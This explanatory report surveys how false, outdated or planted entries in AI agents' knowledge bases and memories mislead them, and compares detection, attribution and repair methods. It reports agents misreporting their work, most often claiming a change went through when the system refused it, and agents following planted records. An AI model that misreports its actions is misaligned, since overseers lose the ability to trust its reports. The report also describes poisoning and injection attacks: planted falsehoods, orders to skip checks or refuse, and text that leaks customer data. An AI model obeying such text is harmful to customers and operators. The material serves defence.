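The other agents challenged a colleague's claim but deferred to the team's history. In one medical case, an agent gave the correct reason for avoiding one drug and then followed the saved guidance against another. Resistance was strongest on the reasoning questions, where agents could work out the answer. An agent can't work out a refund period by reasoning, so a support team's saved tickets would be closer to the medical case.

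Ahn and Chang write that success validates a team's final answer, not every statement made along the way. A ticket that ends with a satisfied customer can still contain a wrong sentence about refunds. A separate model that audited the discussions cut the rate from 79.5% to 45.8% on TruthfulQA, but only to 67.2% on the medical questions, where the false remark was harder for it to detect. A memory system that sorted records more selectively cut the TruthfulQA rate to 34.2%. The experiment favours the insider, who knew the question in advance.

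### False beliefs among honest agents

False claims also spread between honest agents. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put one agent that promoted a falsehood among five honest ones. The agents exchanged messages, kept private notes and searched a small simulated web, where they also published articles. Each of the 540 false claims placed an invented item in a category, such as a nonexistent product in a company's range.

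When asked individually, the models accepted a claim at most 9.1% of the time. After ten rounds in the group, acceptance ranged from 33.7% to 96.0%, depending on the model and on who could message whom. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 35%, GPT-5.5 50% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 88%. Larger models were not reliably safer, since the two largest Qwen models accepted claims more often than the smallest.

When the dishonest agent fell silent after the fifth round, the other agents' acceptance of the falsehood changed by less than one percentage point over the next five rounds. Its articles were still on the simulated web, and the honest agents had their own notes.

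Yu and colleagues tried four remedies with Qwen3-8B, which otherwise accepted 84.4% of the claims. Reminding agents to think independently lowered that to 79.7%, and labelling the original web pages as official lowered it to 83.4%. The labels probably failed because the official pages didn't mention the invented things and so couldn't contradict the claims. Articles refuting the specific claim cut acceptance to 57.1%, and a correction sent to every agent cut it to 27.8%. A company that finds a false refund period should therefore send its agents the correct one as well as deleting the page.

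### Ratings that agents give one another

Agents could also pool their experience of which sources and tools are reliable. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, present Cairn, a service where agents look up a tool, data source or fellow agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Each rating s lies between 0 and 1. The service adds s to a running total α and 1 − s to a total β, both of which start at 1. It then computes

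score = c × α / (α + β) + (1 − c) × 0.5, with c = n / (n + 3)

where n is the amount of evidence so far. A newcomer scores 0.5 with zero confidence. One very bad rating lowers that only to 0.458, so a single liar can do little damage, while ten perfect ratings raise it to 0.82. Evidence loses half its weight every three days, and without new ratings that 0.82 falls to about 0.72 over the first three.

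In simulations, the scores stayed accurate only while most of the raters were honest. Near an even split, dishonest agents who gave everybody else zero made almost all the honest ones look bad. How agents used the scores mattered as much. The system identified nearly all the liars when agents chose partners at random or chose highly rated ones more often, but hardly any when agents refused to deal with anybody below a cut-off, because agents that nobody uses receive no ratings. In 95% of runs, the system caught agents that behaved well for a while and then turned bad.

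These ratings depend on agents finding out whether an answer was right. An agent that calls a broken tool usually gets an error, but an agent that reads a false refund period gets a quick, clear answer that seems helpful, and would probably rate the page highly.

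## Choosing defences for each kind of entry and repairing the knowledge base

Every defence, including ratings between agents, handles some kinds of bad entry and misses others. The table compares eight families of defence against six kinds of bad entry. A cell that begins with "If" gives the condition under which the defence helps.

| Defence | Outdated | Honest mistake | Planted falsehood | Injected instruction | Exfiltrating | One-sided |
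|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before publication | No, it was right when it appeared | If the reviewer knows the fact | If the reviewer knows the fact | If the reviewer sees the text the model will see | If the reviewer checks addresses and links | If the reviewer looks at the whole set of pages |
| Expiry dates | If the owner doesn't renew it by habit | Only shortens its life | Only shortens its life | Only shortens its life | Only shortens its life | Only shortens its life |
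| Detector of injected instructions | No | No | No | If the adversary hasn't reworded the text to pass | If the leak depends on an instruction | No |
| Comparing retrieved entries | If current pages outnumber it | If independent pages outnumber it | If good pages outnumber it | If good pages outnumber it and the model reads each one separately | If other pages contradict a false address | No |
| Further searching | If a newer page exists | If another page has the right fact | If the agent keeps looking after it finds the claim | No | No | If the agent looks for the other side |
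| Limits on actions and data flows | No | No | If the operator labels its source untrusted | If the order asks for something outside the limits | If the limits cover every way out | No |
| A record outside the knowledge base | If another system holds the fact | If another system holds the fact | If another system holds the fact | No | If the right address is on file | No |
| Balanced selection | No | No | No | No | No | If the question is really open |

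Which defences to add first depends on what the agent can do. For an agent that pays people or sends email, limits on its actions come first, because they work however an entry is worded. The operator can then list the few facts that determine a payment and find a system that already stores each one. Detectors are worth adding mainly for text from outsiders. A chatbot that only answers questions needs few limits beyond restrictions on links and images in its replies, but it needs correct facts just as much.

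### The five refund entries in a layered system

Suppose the retailer combines these measures in four layers:

- **Writing.** Only the policy team can edit the refund page, a colleague approves each edit, and the page expires after a year. Software strips hidden text and holds suspicious posts from outsiders for review.
- **Retrieval.** For refund questions, the retriever returns only policy pages.
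- **Reasoning.** One model plans without reading any entries. Another reads the page and returns a number of days. Software compares that number with the limit in the payment system and calls a clerk if they differ.
- **Action.** The payment tool checks the delivery date itself and pays only the card on the order. The email tool accepts only the customer's address, and the chat window shows no outside links or images.

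| Entry | Layer that stops it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct 30-day page | None should | The page expires because nobody renewed it, and a clerk has to handle every request |
| 14-day page | Writing, when it expires; otherwise reasoning | The team renews all its pages at once, and the software skips the comparison for simple questions |
| Planted 45-day page | Retrieval, if it is a ticket; writing, if it comes from one stolen account | The colleague approves it, and the agent quotes 45 days to a customer |
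| Right period, plus an order to skip a check | Reasoning, because the reader can return only a number | The order reaches another agent that has no such restriction |
| Right period, plus text that leaks customer details | Action | The operator has overlooked a way out |

The 14-day page is the most likely of the bad entries to get through, because the payment and email limits don't apply when the agent refuses a refund. So the retailer should run the comparison before any reply that mentions a refund period, as well as before payments.

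The four layers' misses aren't independent. The 14-day page passes the editing rule, the approval and the retrieval rule because the policy team wrote it. If the misses were independent and each layer missed a tenth of bad entries, only one bad entry in 10,000 would pass all four. False alarms add up more predictably. If each layer independently held up 2% of legitimate requests, the four together would hold up nearly 8%.

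### Seven defences against thirteen attacks

Few studies run several defences against several kinds of entry under the same conditions. One exception is RAG Security Bench, the benchmark in which Zhang and colleagues showed that extra correct texts weaken planted ones. Seven of its 13 attacks try to make the system give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker, three try to make it refuse to answer, and three try to make it refuse only when the question contains a trigger phrase. The table gives results for four attacks on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini answering from five retrieved texts. The first four columns of figures are attack success rates in percent, and the last is the percentage of right answers during the first attack.

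| Defence | False account | False account that calls the truth outdated | Order to give a wrong answer | Order to refuse | Right answers, first attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 89 | 94 | 85 | 27 |
| Reword the question before searching | 62 | 96 | 93 | 88 | 25 |
| Flag unusual wording | 60 | 90 | 94 | 85 | 27 |
| Flag vectors of unusual length | 61 | 90 | 94 | 85 | 27 |
| Have the model judge the texts by its own knowledge (InstructRAG) | 57 | 53 | 41 | 7 | 39 |
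| Merge the texts with the model's own knowledge (AstuteRAG) | 58 | 59 | 42 | 8 | 39 |
| Answer from each text separately (RobustRAG) | 31 | 25 | 28 | 53 | 43 |
| Drop suspicious clusters, then add the model's own knowledge (TrustRAG) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 68 |

The two defences that rely on the model's own knowledge worked much better against orders than against plain false accounts. RobustRAG was more effective than those two against false accounts, but it let through over half of the orders to refuse.

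TrustRAG looks like the best defence only when the knowledge base contains few correct texts per question. When Zhang and colleagues added five correct texts for each question, the undefended system answered 98% of questions correctly without an attack and 97% when the planted texts contained instructions to refuse. TrustRAG answered 76% correctly, so the defence did more harm than the attack. It had discarded between 78% and 100% of the good texts, depending on the attack, and often removed everything the retriever returned. It then relied on what the model already knew, which wouldn't include a retailer's refund period.

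### Nineteen current models among false and hostile records

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark that tests models in a simulated company instead of comparing defences. In October 2026, 19 models attempted each of 41 ordinary business tasks three times. The agents could use simulated versions of ten products, including Zendesk for support tickets and Slack for chat. A program between the agent and these systems recorded and blocked every attempted change. Planted records contained false facts, instructions, or claims meant to draw a promise from the agent. For several tasks, the researchers added a "safe twin" that looked the same but in which the requested action was proper. In one task, a customer's comment falsely claims that the company approved a 20% credit, while in the twin the staff had approved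 it. Code flagged possible violations, and a person read every flagged run.

Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 40% contained a violation, and every model followed at least one planted record. In one task, messages in two Slack channels claimed that staff had reopened a support ticket, while Zendesk listed it as solved. Sixteen models reported the ticket as open, in 47 of 57 runs. Planted records in document stores misled the models about as often, in 42 or 43 of 57 runs for each of three stores. Most prompts didn't mention safety, and no separate defence was running, so the figures reflect how the models behave on their own.

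The best overall scores hide large differences between kinds of work:

| Model | Runs with a violation | Tasks done correctly | Violations, confidential fields and planted documents | Violations, refunds and orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22% | 81 of 120 | 3 of 36 | 12 of 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22% | 88 of 123 | 12 of 36 | 0 of 18 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29% | 81 of 123 | 21 of 36 | 0 of 18 |

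The first two models have equal overall rates, but one failed two thirds of the refund runs and the other failed none. These are small samples from six refund tasks, but they are a good reason for a retailer to test a model on the work it will do. Sadon and colleagues advise that when text in a chat or comment contradicts the record a company relies on, the agent should follow the record and report the conflict. The comparison with the payment system applies the same rule in software, so it works even for a model that would have believed the chat.

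### Tests that make a defence look better than it is

Suppose a vendor tests a detector on 900 good entries, 90 with injected instructions and 10 with a false figure. The detector catches every injected instruction but none of the false figures, yet its accuracy is 99% and its recall is 90%. Without those ten entries, it would have scored 100% on both.

RAG Security Bench has similar gaps. All its attacks plant text to cause a wrong answer or a refusal, so it does not test defences against outdated pages or leaks. Rai describes SafeRAG, a 2025 dataset with a wider mix of attacks, including conflicting passages and soft advertising, and reports that even obvious attacks got past common components. Results also may not carry over from one set of questions to another. Giri and colleagues got weaker results on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and treat this as a limit on how far their findings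 generalise.

A detector's accuracy can change with the share of planted texts even when the detector catches none of them. In Zhang and colleagues' tests against PoisonedRAG, the detector that flags vectors of unusual length caught none of the planted texts on the SQuAD question set. About 95% of the retrieved texts were planted, and its accuracy was 5%. On a version of SQuAD with 30 extra correct texts per question, about 12% of the retrieved texts were planted, and its accuracy was 88%. Both accuracies equal the share of good texts, which is what a program that approves everything would score. The detector's published miss rate also fell from 100% to 43%, probably because a question with no planted text among its five retrieved texts counts as having no misses.

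Violation rates also depend on how runs are graded. Sadon and colleagues excluded runs without a usable answer from the rate. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to start one task in all three runs, and counting those refusals as violations would raise its rate from 22% to 24%. A model can also have a low violation rate by accomplishing little. Amazon's Nova Pro committed violations in 23% of its runs but did the task correctly in only 30 of 122.

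A company can avoid most of these traps by running a small test of its own. For each kind of entry in the first table, it can alter some real pages and keep an unaltered copy of each. It can then report the results separately for each kind, along with the share of ordinary questions the agent still answers correctly.

### Tracing a wrong answer to an entry

Some bad entries will get through, and the first sign is often a complaint. Suppose the retailer finds that its agent paid a refund on day 40. Staff need to know which entry caused the refund, but the agent's answer may not name one.

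*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) traces a wrong answer to the text that caused it, without access to the model's internals. During normal operation, the system logs the question, the answer, the identifiers and boundaries of the retrieved passages, and the exact text that went into the prompt. After a complaint, the method picks out suspicious stretches of that text, masks them one at a time and runs the question again. If masking "45 days" in an old ticket changes the answer to 30 days, the ticket caused the error. If no change to the entries removes the error, it may come from the model itself. In tests with five kinds of attack and six models, the method was the best of those compared at finding the responsible words without flagging too much other text. Like RAGuard, it can miss two bad entries that agree.

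*Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) addresses the same problem and works on whole entries. It narrows the knowledge base to a set of candidates, scores how responsible each one is for the wrong answer, and then sets a threshold based on those scores.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for the adversary's answer before the model replies. Their method, TRACE, measures how much each token affects the model's next words:

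influence(x) = ‖∇ₓ log P(y | text)‖

Here x is the token's vector and y is a set phrase, "Yes, the answer is:". The influence is large if a small change to x would greatly change the probability that the model continues with y. TRACE then works in three steps:

1. It finds the five most influential tokens in each retrieved text, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring tokens into phrases.
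2. It keeps phrases that recur in at least a₁ of the texts.
3. It puts each of those phrases in place of y and measures influence again. If an influential phrase recurs in at least a₂ texts, it raises an alert and names that phrase.

Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on the PoisonedRAG attack, with five retrieved texts and five planted texts per question. With a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 2, it detected over 90% of attacks on nearly all of the six models. The phrases it identified matched the adversary's answer about 90% of the time on two question sets and at least 70% on the third. With Llama-3.1-8B, it took about 1.2 seconds per question. RAGForensics, an earlier method, took 9 seconds and needs someone to supply the wrong answer first.

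TRACE's best false-alarm rate, under 10%, came from stricter settings than its best recall. At one balanced setting, it averaged 88% recall and 13% false alarms. It depends on planted texts that agree with one another, so a single 45-day page could not trigger an alert at any of these settings. Good texts that agree can also trigger an alert. On 17 sets of good texts in which at least three supported the right answer, the false-alarm rate was 39%. An alert therefore means that several texts support the same answer, and someone still has to check whether it is true. The operator must also run the model locally, because the calculation needs access to the model's internals.

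### Quarantine or correction

Quarantine hides an entry from the retriever but keeps it for investigation. It suits an entry that staff suspect was planted, because the text and its edit history are evidence. Quarantining the retailer's only refund page leaves the agent without a refund rule, so staff should restore the last good version at the same time. Correction suits an honest mistake by a known author.

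Deciding whether to remove a whole entry or only one sentence is harder. Cui and Liu argue that dropping a whole passage also discards sound information, and that a short planted span can survive when software later splits the text differently. But an adversary who added one sentence may have changed others, so removing only the span is safest when the version history shows exactly what the adversary edited.

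Agents' memories pose this problem in an acute form. *memorywire* (2026) describes a recovery test with 30 planted memories, scored as

recovery = harmonic mean(share of bad entries removed, share of good content kept) × resistance to their return

Doing nothing and wiping the memory both scored zero. Suspicious-content detectors scored only 0.036 because they search for commands and leaked secrets rather than plausible false facts. Source records and rollback to an earlier state worked much better. The only automatic way to remove an instruction embedded in an otherwise legitimate memory was to destroy the entry, so the design sends such entries to a person.

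An agent asked to clean its own memory often removes too much. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted a bad memory in each of 310 cases, then gave 24 agent set-ups a general clean-up request that did not mention it. The agents removed or neutralised the bad memory in 86.3% of the cases where it had been saved, but they also kept all the required good memories in only 56.1%. This second rate ranged from 21% to 93% between set-ups, and the same memory software could rank near the top with one agent program and at the bottom with another. A language model judged these outcomes and agreed with human labels about 91% of the time.

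### Deleted text that the agent can still retrieve

Correcting the page in the wiki doesn't correct the searchable copy. Eric, whose agent kept returning a withdrawn 180-day refund policy, separates the list of valid sources from the copies that software builds out of it. Only a rebuild removed the false policy from the agent's prompt. Eric's checks for a completed removal suit any knowledge base:

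1. The source list marks the version as withdrawn.
2. The software marks every passage made from that version as invalid.
3. The live index has been rebuilt or replaced.
4. A fixed test question no longer retrieves the old text.
5. Caches, replicas and backups have caught up.

Routine updates can prevent some of these leftovers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that when a document changes, software should delete all its old passages before adding new ones, and store a version and an indexing time with each passage. New passages may take a while to become searchable in a database spread over several machines, so it is worth asking the fixed question again later.

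The test question should also cover indirect routes. In an example from *MemoryDojo* (2026), a search returned 12 facts, none of them planted. The memory system then added seven linked past conversations to the prompt, one of which contained the planted text. A search for the text itself would have missed this route.

Many vector databases connect each vector to its neighbours and search by following these connections. Deleting an entry typically hides its record, but the connections formed while it was present can remain. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) therefore sets a stricter test for deletion, that later searches return what they would have returned if the entry had never existed. For one refund page, any difference is probably small, and rebuilding the index from clean sources removes it.

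Data left behind after deletion matters more when the entry held private information. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, read the raw index files of three databases and recovered vectors that users had deleted. From deleted vectors of face images, they identified the right person 99% of the time. Their remedy encrypts the vectors and throws away the key on deletion, which took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors. An attacker needs access to the stored files, so the risk is greatest for backups and shared disks.

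Operators who let an agent do this work should check the result themselves. In Sadon and colleagues' benchmark, the most common violation was a false claim, typically that a change had gone through when the system had refused it.

### Answers and notes that came from the entry

Staff can also use the tracing log to find the customers an entry affected, by listing every conversation that had the entry in its prompt from the day it appeared until the day the rebuilt index went live. For the 45-day page, they can then look for refunds paid between day 31 and day 45. Refusals caused by the 14-day page leave no payment to search for, so staff have to use the conversations alone to find customers who wrote in from day 15 to day 30, and offer them refunds.

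Saved notes need the same treatment. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback should cover summaries and search indexes as well as the original memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback method in only 27 of 435 works, and no work reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, have since measured both. Their system records which memories, claims and tool results each step used. Starting from a memory known to be bad, it follows these links forward, keeps anything with separate support, and reruns only the steps that affect the final answer. The table gives results in percent for 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. The third column shows how often a corrected failure came back when the researchers repeated the request with the repaired memory.

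| Repair | Answer corrected | Failure came back | Good memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every memory the agent retrieved | 34.0 | 43.1 | 78.9 | 4.1 |
| Wipe the memory | 40.7 | 19.7 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Have a model decide what to repair | 77.3 | 12.1 | 100 | 9.8 |
| Follow the links, rerun selected steps | 85.3 | 26.6 | 100 | 5.7 |
| Follow the links, rerun nearly everything | 84.0 | 7.1 | 100 | 24.0 |

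When only selected steps were rerun, the failure came back in 78.1% of corrected cases involving outdated memories, the kind of case closest to the 14-day page. For a rule that decides payments, the fuller rerun is worth the roughly 18 extra model calls it takes.

The test provides less evidence about notes derived from a bad memory. The system found separate support for 141 of 143 such notes and quarantined none, but its check is lenient. One unaffected source is enough, even if it supports only part of the note, and a user's statement can count as that source. A support agent's users are customers, so a note based on a customer's claim that the refund period is 45 days could survive the repair. The retailer would do better to accept only the policy page or the payment system as support for a refund period. Rollback also can't recover money already paid or unsend an email.

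Staff can test whether the falsehood is gone by comparing the repaired agent with one that never saw it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes After-DeleteBench, which makes this comparison and checks whether an agent reconstructs deleted information, saves it again or recalls it in a later session. The retailer could ask both agents about refunds a few weeks after the repair, in case notes or summaries written since then have reintroduced the false 45-day figure.
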